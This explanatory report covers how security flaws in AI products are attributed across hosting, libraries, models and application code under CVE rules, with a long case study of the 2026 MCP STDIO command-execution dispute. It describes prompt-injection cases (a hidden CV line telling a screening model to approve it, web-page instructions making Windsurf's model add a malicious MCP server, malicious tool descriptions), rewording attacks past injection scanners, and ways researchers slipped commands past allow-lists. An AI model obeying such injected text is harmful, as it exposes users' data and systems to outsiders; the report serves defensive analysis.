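# Attributing Security Risk Across the Layers of AI Products

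## The parts of an AI product and what counts as a flaw in one

An AI product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts incoming mail, is software that relies on a trained model for part of its work. Few companies build the whole product themselves. They typically rent computers from a cloud provider, install libraries that other people maintain, download a model or pay to use one over the internet, and write the remaining features. When someone finds a security flaw in the product, it is often unclear which part the flaw belongs to. The answer affects who can repair it and which other products have the same flaw. Makers of ordinary software have dealt with this problem for decades, since they too build on borrowed code. But their existing methods suit AI models poorly, because a model's behaviour isn't written line by line and can't be corrected by editing a line.

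### The four layers

The parts of an AI product fall into four layers: the hosting platform, the libraries, the model and the application features. A component is a single part within a layer, such as one library, and its supplier is the organisation or project that makes and maintains it. A product is downstream of the components it uses and can inherit flaws from any of them.

The hosting platform consists of the machines and the software that shares them among customers. It includes processors, GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), storage, networks and the virtualisation software that makes one physical computer behave as several. A cloud provider usually supplies the platform and mainly promises that one customer cannot read or alter what belongs to another. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) recounts that early cloud customers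 did not know whether they or the provider were responsible for a breach. Responsibility was eventually shared, with the provider taking the infrastructure, hardware and virtualisation. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also expects the platform provider to offer encryption, tools for controlling access and notice of incidents. The provider repairs this layer by patching its own machines, which customers may never notice, but customers usually still have to patch the operating system on any virtual machine they rent.

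Libraries are code that the product runs but other people wrote. In an AI product they include PyTorch, which is widely used to build and run neural networks, and larger programs such as inference servers, which load a model into memory and answer requests to it over a network. Most come from open-source projects whose licences disclaim any warranty, so any promises the makers do make about security are in the documentation, which may say, for example, which files are safe to load or whether a server checks who is calling. To fix a flaw, the project has to publish a corrected version and every downstream product then has to install it. It can be hard to check whether a product has the corrected version, because, as *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out, AI projects number their releases irregularly. The inference program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as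 b7824, and other projects ship a moving "latest" tag, so tools that expect ordinary version numbers fail.

The model is a set of numerical weights that a developer produced by training. Its supplier is the laboratory that trained it, or a company that later altered it substantially. If the weights are open, anyone can download and run them. Suppliers promise less about security here than in any other layer. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which works most of the time, and they may publish a model card, a document that sets out its intended use and known weaknesses. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that developers change a model's rules indirectly, by changing the data and training that produce them. More training can make a bad response rarer without ruling it out, and it does not change copies of open weights that people have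 already downloaded.

Application features are everything the product's maker adds: the standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the document search, the connections to mail or databases, the permission checks and the screen the user sees. The maker promises, explicitly or not, that users will see only what they are entitled to see and that the product will act only as they wish. The maker can often repair a feature in a day by changing code or withdrawing a permission. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, from the research organisation RAND, holds that most real-world failures start in the "glue code" that joins the parts, not in the model. This is a judgement rather than a count of failures, but if it is even roughly right, application features fail most often and are also the easiest layer to repair.

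Hardware and its firmware belong to the hosting platform, whether a cloud provider or the product's maker owns the machines. A tool is a function that the model can trigger, such as one that sends a message. The tool's code counts as a library if an outside project supplies it and as an application feature if the product's maker wrote it. In either case, the decision to connect the tool and the permissions it gets are application features.

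The same reasoning applies to connecting protocols. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an application to discover and call tools. Programs that implement it are libraries, and the written specification belongs with them because many products share it. An MCP server announces each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a format for its inputs. The model treats the description as trusted text. Yang and colleagues note that a malicious description can therefore steer the model even when the tool's code has no bug.

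Other schemes divide the same parts differently. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI has three layers (platform, application and usage) and puts the model inside the platform. Yang and colleagues have four layers, sorted by the evidence that proves a flaw, so they group inference servers with the hosting environment and give tools a layer of their own. An exposed page or a vulnerable version number is enough to prove a flaw in infrastructure. Proving one in a tool requires reading and understanding its code or description. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, and a weakness in its behaviour shows only when a tester interacts with it. A model's resistance to hostile prompts is a statistic that takes many trials to estimate. This scheme suits a tester, but dividing by supplier is more useful for attribution, which depends on who made a part and who can change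 it. The difference in evidence still matters, because one successful hostile prompt is much weaker evidence about a model than one matching version number is about a library.

### Weakness, vulnerability, severity and risk

A weakness is a type of mistake. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues these types in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The entry CWE-89, for example, covers SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

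The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance, in a particular product, of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether the system works). The definition also refers to violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". An exploit is the input, code or series of steps an attacker uses to cause harm through a vulnerability.

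The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives identifiers such as CVE-2020-29380 to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so that different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. Each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns these IDs within a stated scope, and many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. CNAs decide how many IDs a set of flaws needs mainly by asking whether each flaw is independently fixable, meaning that it can be repaired without repairing another.

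Whether something violates a policy depends on what the supplier undertook to prevent, and the clearest undertakings are security boundaries. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows describe a boundary as a logical separation between code and data with different levels of trust. Two virtual machines on one computer have such a boundary between them, and Microsoft intends to issue a security update if a severe enough flaw lets someone break through it. Windows Server Containers, a lighter way of dividing a machine, share the core of the operating system, and Microsoft states that they are not meant to keep hostile customers apart. An attacker who crosses from one customer's share of the machine to another's may do the same damage in both cases, but Microsoft undertook to guard against this only for virtual machines. CNAs reason similarly. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE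 IDs for software around the Erlang programming language, requires that a flaw violate a security property the system is designed to enforce.

Severity describes how bad a vulnerability is. It is usually scored from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw and leaves out the metrics that would adjust the score to a particular organisation. It also assumes the worst where facts are missing. If a supplier announces a vulnerability without details, NVD's policy is to score it 10.0, so a maximum score can reflect a lack of information from the supplier.

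The risk a flaw poses depends partly on how the product is deployed. NIST, the US standards agency, treats risk as a function of the harm an event would cause and how likely the event is. A critical flaw in an inference server that accepts connections only from one trusted machine may pose less risk than a moderate flaw in a public web page.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a language model treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does so. This is indirect injection, because the candidate never had access to the tool. David C traces the problem to the way models work. A database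 can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and it enforces no security boundary within a prompt. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely.

A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. *SoK* (2026), a study that classifies injection attacks, defines jailbreaks by their target, the model's safety training, and injections by their mechanism, the overriding of a trusted instruction. Some attacks are both, but others are only one. Making a translation tool write computer code, for example, is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no system prompt, coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak, since there is no trusted instruction to override.

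The attackers tend to differ too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas indirect injections arrive in web pages, emails and documents that the model retrieves. A defence against one also does not carry over to the other. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent secure against jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection, in which the user types the overriding text, because its safety training may permit the task it is tricked into doing.

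### Four separate questions

People who argue about a flaw in an AI product often treat four questions as one: where the defect is, which products it affects, how serious it is in each, and who must act. The answers can involve different organisations.

A bug in a library may affect every product that contains the faulty code, or only those that run it, and its seriousness depends on what each product exposes to attackers. The library's maintainers must correct the code, and then each affected product's supplier must ship the correction, even though that supplier made no mistake. Under the CVE Program's rules, when a product updates a library to remove a vulnerability, the update does not count as a new vulnerability in the product, and the product's advisory should cite the library's CVE ID.

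Responsibility for model behaviour is spread across more parties. CoSAI describes an attack in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it, and the platform provider for keeping the damage from spreading between customers. The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach. CoSAI's principle is one accountable party for each component, so a single incident can have four. But if David C is right that nobody can fully remove the susceptibility, the model provider is accountable for something it can only reduce and disclose. The application developer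 can make the most effective repair in this case.

Courts may draw the line in yet another place. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material and held them at fault as makers of the system.

### An office assistant as an example

One example is an assistant that a company builds for its own staff. It answers questions by searching company documents, reads incoming mail and can send mail on an employee's behalf. The company rents GPU servers from a cloud provider and installs an open-weight model, an open-source inference server and PyTorch on them. It could instead send each request to a model that another firm hosts. Staff would see the same features, but the parts would come from different makers.

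| Part | Self-hosted assistant | Assistant that calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that run the model | The cloud provider supplies them; the company configures them | The model host supplies or rents them |
| PyTorch and the inference server | Open-source projects write them; the company installs and updates them | The model host chooses and updates its own serving software |
| Model | A laboratory releases the weights; the company keeps a copy and decides when to replace it | The model host runs the model and can replace it |
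| Document search, mail reading, mail sending, permissions | The company | The company |

A company that hosts its own model is responsible for most of the upkeep. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* states that a customer running its own model on rented servers must secure the weights and the interface around them, and that the cloud provider is generally not responsible for flaws in a model the customer chose. This position benefits Oracle as a cloud provider, but it is justified, because the provider did not pick the model and may not know which one is running.

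A company that calls a hosted model avoids much of that work, but it also knows much less about the software it depends on. When someone publishes a flaw in PyTorch, the self-hosting company can look up which version it has, while the company calling a hosted model has to ask its supplier. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues write that defenders increasingly have little or no view into large parts of the systems that train and run their AI, and no established way to measure the risk they inherit.

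The last row of the table is the same in both columns. In either version, a stranger can email the company, and the model that reads the email can also search internal documents and send mail out. Moving the model to another firm's servers doesn't change this, and the company alone decides what the assistant may do with a stranger's message.

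## How the CVE rules decide which component has the vulnerability

The rules that CNAs follow when they assign CVE IDs are the closest thing to an agreed method of attribution for software built from many suppliers' parts. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules are written as a numbered list, but those that matter for attribution fall into a natural order that anyone can work through, including a company that never assigns an ID itself. Here, as in the rules, "must" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice.

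| Step | Question | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can an attacker use the flaw to break a security policy? | 4.1, 4.1.2 | If not, there is no vulnerability and no ID |
| 2 | Could someone repair each flaw without repairing the others? | 4.1.9, 4.2.11, 4.2.12 | If so, separate IDs; if not, or if the CNA can't tell, one ID |
| 3 | Do several products contain the same vulnerable code? | 4.2.13 | If so, one ID for all of them; if not, or if the CNA can't tell, separate IDs |
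| 4 | Does a product become vulnerable by using another product's function or specification? | 4.2.14 | If a secure way to use it exists, or if the CNA can't tell, an ID for each vulnerable user; if none exists, one ID for all |
| 5 | Which CNA's scope fits the vulnerable component best? | 4.2.1, 4.2.16 | That CNA has the first chance to assign |

### Whether a vulnerability exists

The program's glossary defines a product broadly enough to include services, libraries, open-source projects and written specifications, though the definition does not mention model weights. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to base the decision to assign a CVE ID solely on the type of technology, and its examples include cloud services and artificial intelligence. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report just because the flaw is in an AI system. Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability,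 whether it occurs in an AI system or any other software.

A supplier's opinion carries more weight when it confirms a vulnerability in its product than when it denies one. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, rule 4.1.1 recommends that other CNAs agree. There is no matching rule for denials, which the reporter can contest.

Rule 4.1.6 matters for AI products because many rely on filters that catch most but not all attacks. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability. Suppose an application scans incoming text for prompt injections, and an attacker rewords one until the scanner misses it. On its own, that is an expected limitation. But if a programming error makes the scanner skip everything after the first page, that is a specific implementation flaw, which the rule treats as an exception. The rule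 also makes an exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, the previous version, gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. The new wording focuses on how the technique works rather than what the supplier advertised. It still leaves open whether a model's trained refusals are a detection technique.

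The rules also separate malware from products that someone has tampered with. Rule 4.1.7 prohibits assigning a CVE ID to a package written as malware. If an attacker takes over the maintainer's account for a legitimate library and publishes a version that steals passwords, rule 4.1.8 applies instead, and a CNA may treat the altered product as vulnerable. Because the rule uses "may", two CNAs could handle similar compromises differently without breaking the rules.

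### How many vulnerabilities there are

A single report often describes several problems, which CNAs separate by asking whether each is independently fixable. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, which the current rules have replaced, treated a bug as independently fixable if someone could write a fix for it alone, even if the supplier chose to fix several in one release. A common sign that bugs are independently fixable is that they affect different versions of the product.

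Suppose an inference server fails to check passwords on one of its web addresses and also crashes on oversized images. An attacker might use the first bug to reach the second, but they are still two vulnerabilities because the maintainers could fix either one without fixing the other. In a contrasting example from Rule 4.1.10, a number grows too large for the space set aside for it and wraps round to a small value (an integer overflow), so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow). If the second error happens only when the first does, the two should count as one vulnerability.

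Not all CNAs interpret "independently fixable" in the same way. The glossary's definition compares one vulnerability with another. Under the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist, a change to the affected product alone must be able to fix the problem. If an application's problem comes from a model it calls, and only the model's supplier could fix it, the application would fail the foundation's test, but the glossary's definition would not settle the question.

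### Shared code and misused functions

Two CVE rules decide most cases that cross layers. Rule 4.2.13 covers products that contain the same vulnerable code, and rule 4.2.14 covers products that go wrong because of how they use something another supplier made. Three invented cases show how the rules work.

In the first case, a tokenizer library, which splits text into the units a model reads, writes past the end of its memory when it processes a very long word. An inference server, a document search tool and a chat application all install the library. There is one bug in one piece of code, so rule 4.2.13 allows only one ID. The ID identifies the flaw in the library, and every vulnerable product shares that ID.

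The inference server's supplier might find this bug. If the supplier and the library's maintainers are both CNAs, rule 4.2.16.6 requires the supplier to notify the maintainers and let them assign a CVE ID first. If only the supplier is a CNA, it can assign one only if its own scope covers the library. Some scopes do include third-party code. For example, the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) lists the network equipment maker NETGEAR as covering third-party components in its products when no other CNA covers them.

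All three products then ship the corrected library. Rule 4.1.11 prohibits a new ID for the update, and a product that has not updated remains vulnerable under the library's ID. One of the three might never have been at risk, perhaps because it shortens long words before passing them to the library. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot in which suppliers address such differences by adding their own status to upstream records.

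In the second case, the developers of one inference server write a flawed function for loading images, and a second server's developers copy it into their own code. Under Rule 4.2.13, the two products must share one ID because they are vulnerable through shared code. This holds even though each team must write and release its own patch, which could make the flaws look like two independently fixable vulnerabilities. One server may have a fix weeks before the other, so a customer who reads that a fix exists for that ID still has to check which product it is for.

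The rule on deferring to the upstream supplier is also hard to apply to copied code, because it concerns dependencies, the components that a product uses, and a pasted function is no longer quite a dependency. The second team may not remember where it got the code. If both suppliers are CNAs and know of the flaw before it is public, rule 4.2.16.3 recommends that they work out the assignment together.

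The third case involves a library that fills in prompt templates. Its main function takes a template, which may contain commands, and a separate list of values to insert. The documentation tells developers to write the template themselves and to put users' text only in the values. An application's developer puts users' text in the template by mistake, which lets an attacker run commands on the server. The library works as documented and there is a secure way to use it, so under rule 4.2.14 the application gets the CVE ID and the library doesn't. If a second application has the same flaw, it gets its own ID.

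Suppose instead that the function also executed commands in the values and offered no way to turn this off. No developer could then use it securely, so all the applications would share a single CVE ID, and the useful fix would be in the library. The assignment depends on whether a secure way to use the function exists, which is also a central question in the dispute over MCP. The rules do not say how easy the secure way has to be. A setting mentioned only in a source-code comment is technically an option, but few developers will find it. Rule 4.1.3 can help here because it recommends treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

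A CNA that cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one ID, but a CNA that cannot tell whether two products share code, or whether a function can be used securely, should assign several. The rules don't explain this difference, but there is a practical case for it. Fixes for two bugs in one product usually reach customers in a single update, while two products need separate updates, and one supplier's customers might overlook a record that seemed to be about the other's product. However, when nobody is sure that a library function can be used securely, the IDs go to the applications that use it, and the library that may have caused the problem gets none. Rules 4.5.3.8 and 4.5.3.9 let CNAs correct such mistakes later by merging or splitting IDs, and CNAs must reject any published ID that a merger makes redundant.

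### First refusal

Once it is clear which component has the flaw, rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the component's supplier, the first opportunity to assign an ID. This lets people who know the code decide, but it also lets a supplier judge reports against its own product, so the rules limit a CNA's power to refuse an ID.

The limits depend on whether the flaw is already public. If it is, and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID. That may be a CNA of last resort, which covers products outside every other CNA's scope. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that a vulnerability exists, the person asking must open a dispute. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA accepts that a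 vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign an ID, another CNA with suitable scope may do so. The August 2026 revision added this last option; previously, every such refusal led to a dispute.

At its January 2026 meeting, the CVE Board (2026), which governs the program, heard that the 72-hour limit should start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. Members acknowledged that the ambiguous language could mislead people. The August revision did not change the paragraph, which still describes a CNA that "does not respond within 72 hours" without mentioning a prior determination, so a researcher who reads the rule literally will expect an answer sooner than the Board intends.

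The revision added a way for a CNA to lose its right of first refusal. Rule 3.2.4.2 requires CNAs to let people request an ID without accepting terms that restrict assigning IDs and publishing records. A CNA that accepts requests only through a scheme with such terms effectively waives that right.

Many components have no supplier CNA. Requests for CVE IDs for these components can go to MITRE, which runs a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request, but it will accept one from the person who found the flaw if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. It checks for reasonable evidence only "to the extent practical" and leaves the finder and the supplier to coordinate the disclosure.

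### Disputes

Anyone may dispute the assignment of an ID, the content of a record or a decision that a vulnerability exists. A dispute starts with the responsible CNA and can then go to that CNA's Root and to a Top-Level Root, which heads a hierarchy of CNAs. The Council of Roots, made up of the Top-Level Roots, makes the final decision if it chooses to take the case. Under the CVE Program's 2022 dispute policy, a CNA had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. The program revised the policy in July 2025, after many people had complained that the process was a "black box".

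In one real case, an appeal took more than four months. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool and library, are a CNA for their own code. According to *a CVE dispute* on daniel.haxx.se, which gives curl's side, a researcher found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose host name began with a dot. The maintainers fixed the code in December 2025 but declined to assign an ID. Such names are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attack would require several unlikely conditions and, in most cases, local access. The researcher appealed on 10 February 2026. MITRE, acting as Top-Level Root, asked the maintainers for their reasons again in May and June and upheld their refusal on 24 June.

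Curl's maintainers also refused because every ID they publish creates work for security teams around the world, and they did not want to cause that for a problem they rated "lower than LOW". The concern is sensible, but it brings likelihood into a decision that is supposed to be about whether a vulnerability exists. MITRE calls this kind of threshold a "bug bar" and reports that it often causes disputes. If other suppliers set the bar differently, a flaw in one library can get an ID while an equally serious flaw in another does not.

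Refusals are not always final. In the dispute that the CVE Board discussed in January, a supplier did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. The CNA acting for the researcher took the case to MITRE and eventually published the record itself.

When disagreement persists after publication, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 disputed records among 31,103 from 2023, or about 0.4%. This suggests that few people contest published records, though runZero says the effort of disputing one may discourage people. The figure also leaves out refusals like curl's, which never produced a record. Members of the CVE Board have disagreed about how to handle permanently disputed records. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, while others preferred to show users of the record both views.

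### Frontier AI companies as CNAs

AI models now find vulnerabilities faster than the CVE process can comfortably handle. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quoted a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco of 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. In the same article, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE program, said that AI companies should be better represented in the program.

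An AI company can assign CVE IDs in two roles. As a supplier, it assigns them for flaws in its own products. According to Callahan (2026), Anthropic became a supplier CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers software and services it develops, maintains or distributes. It therefore has first refusal on reports about them. As a researcher, a company assigns IDs for flaws it finds in other people's products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for the researcher role during a six-month trial.

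Some of the conditions give the product's supplier the first say in who assigns the ID. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must not assign one. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell it that it can choose any CNA, and may assign the ID itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The company must also supply evidence that others can reproduce, have a person validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix.

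The CVE Program tells pilot members not to assign an ID when an attacker's input can reach a flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that has no real security relevance. This condition goes further than the general rules. It is useful because a model can produce large numbers of such findings. But it also makes the first step of the procedure depend on guesses about how people deploy a product, and an AI company may know little about how a small library's users run it.

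### What the procedure leaves to judgment

Rule 4.4 calls for CNAs to use judgment, including on what counts as reasonable evidence, what "independently fixable" means and whether a flaw violates an implicit security policy. That last judgment is especially hard for AI products because their suppliers often promise little in writing. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name. In mid-2025, a working group was drafting a playbook for AI-related vulnerabilities, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). These judgments may also change over time, because Rule 4.1.13 allows for shifts in attitude. Unencrypted communication, for example, was once normal practice but is now considered a weakness, and the same could happen to behaviour that AI suppliers now treat as acceptable.

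A CVE record must name an affected product, the type of flaw and a public reference. The rules do not require a severity score or an estimate of risk in a particular deployment, and they contain no test of negligence. In the tokenizer case, the chat application's supplier appears among the affected parties although it wrote none of the faulty code.

For the same reason, counting CVE IDs is a poor way to compare layers. One bug in a library that a thousand products install gets one ID, whereas ten applications that misuse a correctly written function get ten. The count would make the application layer look ten times worse, even if the library bug endangered far more people.

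The absence of an ID is weak evidence as well. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA told US federal agencies in August that the CVE list is not comprehensive and that they should also deal with vulnerabilities missing from it. Some gaps follow from the rules. Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. If a company makes the template mistake in an office assistant built only for its own staff, the resulting vulnerability will probably never appear in a CVE record.

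## Disputes over insecure designs and defaults in shared software

A shared library can work as its makers intended and still cause the same security hole in many products. The makers then say the products' developers misused it, while the people who found the holes say the design made the mistake likely. Under Rule 4.2.14, the products normally receive the CVE IDs, provided there is a secure way to use the library. A 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects applications to tools, illustrates the rule's scope.

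### How MCP starts a local program

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was originally meant to connect one application, such as the Claude desktop app, to a program on the same computer. The application is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. They communicate in two main ways. Over HTTP, the client connects to the web address of a server that is already running. Over STDIO (standard input and output, the text channels programs use to exchange data), the client starts the server itself.

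To start an MCP server, the client reads a configuration entry containing a command and its arguments. For a calendar tool, the command might be npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and the argument would be the name of the calendar package. The client passes both to MCP's software development kit (SDK), the official library for building clients and servers. The SDK runs the command through the operating system and then tries to exchange MCP messages with the new program. If the program is not an MCP server, the client gets an error, but the command has already run.

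This is harmless as long as the developer or the computer's owner writes the entry. It becomes a risk when a web application lets users add their own MCP servers on a settings page. If the office assistant described earlier had such a page, anyone with an account could enter a command that copies the document store to another machine, and the assistant's server would run it.

### What OX Security tested and what it estimated

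In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, the security company OX Security called this behaviour a systemic vulnerability in MCP, present in the official SDKs for every supported programming language. Its researchers had run commands on six production platforms and sent suppliers more than 30 reports.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways researchers got their own commands into the configuration. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave a login token to anyone who requested one, and its settings then accepted any command. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain commands, such as npx, so the researchers put their own command in npx's arguments. DocsGPT didn't offer STDIO on its settings page, but its server accepted it if someone altered the request in transit. In Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant, hidden instructions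 in a web page got the model to add a malicious server to the configuration without the user clicking anything.

OX's headline figures rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 6 live platforms | OX ran commands on them |
| 9 of 11 MCP registries | OX submitted a trial malicious entry, and nine accepted it |
| 7,000 servers | OX scanned public internet addresses for servers with STDIO active |
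| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | OX extrapolated from its scan |
| 150 million downloads | A total of package downloads, not of users or installations |

The six platforms are the best evidence, because the attack worked on each. The 7,000 servers are weaker evidence, because a server with STDIO active is exploitable only if an outsider can influence the command, and the scan doesn't establish that. OX extrapolated its larger figure of up to 200,000 servers from the scan, according to the press article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Some retellings dropped the "up to". For example, bdtechtalks wrote of "more than 200,000 public servers potentially exposed" in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* points out that automated build systems and mirrors inflate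 download counts.

The registry test revealed a real but separate weakness, which can affect any registry that publishes code without reviewing it. Someone who installs a malicious server from such a registry has chosen to run an attacker's program, and checking the command wouldn't help if it is the one the registry lists.

Patch Day Alert knew of no confirmed attacks by criminals when it wrote about the findings.

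### Checking the CVE IDs

OX's main post announces ten CVE IDs and lists ten products, but the list contains only nine different IDs because CVE-2026-33224 appears twice, once for Bisheng and once for Jaaz. OX's advisory instead gives Jaaz's ID as CVE-2026-30616, and the record for that ID confirms this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Jaaz 1.0.30, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) lists MITRE as the assigner.

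That leaves CVE-2026-33224 for Bisheng, but there is little evidence for it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists the ID with an undefined product and no severity score, and its description only repeats a summary of OX's findings. A company that runs Bisheng should therefore search for the product's name as well as the ID.

The advisory covers 17 products, 12 of which have IDs. LangFlow is one of the five without. Other details in the advisory need checking too:

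- OX lists Flowise versions above 3.1.0 as affected, whereas Patch Day Alert reports that version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw. OX probably reversed the sign.
- OX rates the Jaaz flaw critical, but INCIBE shows a score of 7.3, which is high rather than critical.
- OX includes CVE-2025-54994 among earlier findings with the same core issue. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) describes it as command injection in an MCP server's own code. The attacker in that case exploits a server that is already running and has no need to choose the command that starts it.

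All 12 IDs belong to downstream products rather than to MCP itself, but people have already confused the two. CVE-2026-30623 identifies a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from different suppliers. LiteLLM's developers fixed it in version 1.83.7, but their notice, which Patch Day Alert cites, is titled "Command Injection via Anthropic's MCP SDK". *MCP Security*, documentation from another project called llmist, describes the same ID as an instance of the problem across all four official SDKs. A developer who relied on that description might update the SDK and leave the vulnerable version of LiteLLM in place.

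### Who should check the command

OX says Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, that STDIO's way of starting programs was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for sanitising input. Other suppliers answered similarly. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain, which makes a library for building AI applications, as saying that the application's author is responsible for input from untrusted sources. It also reports that, after OX's first report, Anthropic added to its security documentation that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution".

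Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the SDK does not protect the client and a server it has started from each other, because a malicious server can already run any code. It also states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". This reasoning covers an owner who starts a malicious server, but it fits OX's web applications less well, because the attacker there is a third party who chooses what the client will start.

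Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, defends Anthropic's position in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). He accepts that the downstream bugs are real but argues that OX has put the flaw in the wrong place. Many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, a notebook program, has started programs this way since about 2015. The version-control tool Git runs scripts called hooks, and nobody considers that a vulnerability in itself. The vulnerability CVE-2024-32002 arose because a malicious repository could write its own script into the hooks directory during download. On this view, the flaw is always at the point where untrusted input reaches the command.

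Hirschberg also compares the approvals different tools require. Claude Desktop and Cursor, a code editor, ask the user to approve each MCP server and then need a restart, which he rates as medium protection. VS Code's development containers can run a command on the user's own machine as soon as someone opens a folder, without asking. The comparison is fair for desktop programs, where the person who approves the command also owns the computer, but many of OX's examples are web services. On Bisheng, for example, anyone could register an account and run commands on someone else's machine.

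OX argues for an upstream fix mainly because one change to the SDKs would protect every product that installs the new version. It suggests either a list of allowed commands or "manifest-only execution", which would presumably limit the SDK to running programs declared in advance. Both proposals are difficult because the SDK receives only a command, with no indication of whether a developer or a stranger wrote it.

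Lists of allowed commands have also failed repeatedly. OX got past the lists in Flowise and Upsonic. WeKnora, a document search tool from Tencent, allowed only npx and a similar command, uvx, and blocked dangerous arguments. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-30861* (2026), attackers could still run code by using npx to start another program with an argument the developers hadn't blocked. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30861* reports that WeKnora's developers eventually turned off STDIO servers altogether. Because npx runs whatever package the user names, allowing it with free choice of arguments gives little protection. A list of complete, fixed commands would work, but each product needs different commands, so the SDK's makers could not write one list for everyone.

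### Applying the "secure way" test

OX's own advice largely answers the question in rule 4.2.14. OX tells developers to keep users' input away from the STDIO settings or to let users run only trusted commands configured beforehand. Since this is a secure way to use the function, each vulnerable product gets its own ID under the rule. The IDs issued so far fit that pattern. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54449* describes a later one for LangBot, a chatbot platform that let logged-in users add a server with any command.

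The test is harder to apply when a product's selling point is that users can connect any local server. Allowing only fixed commands would remove that feature, but the supplier can limit it to administrators or run each user's servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few privileges. Some suppliers rejected OX's reports because they already used sandboxes. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that attackers can still use its computing power for free. The rule doesn't specify how much of a feature a supplier may have to give up before the secure way stops counting as a way to use it.

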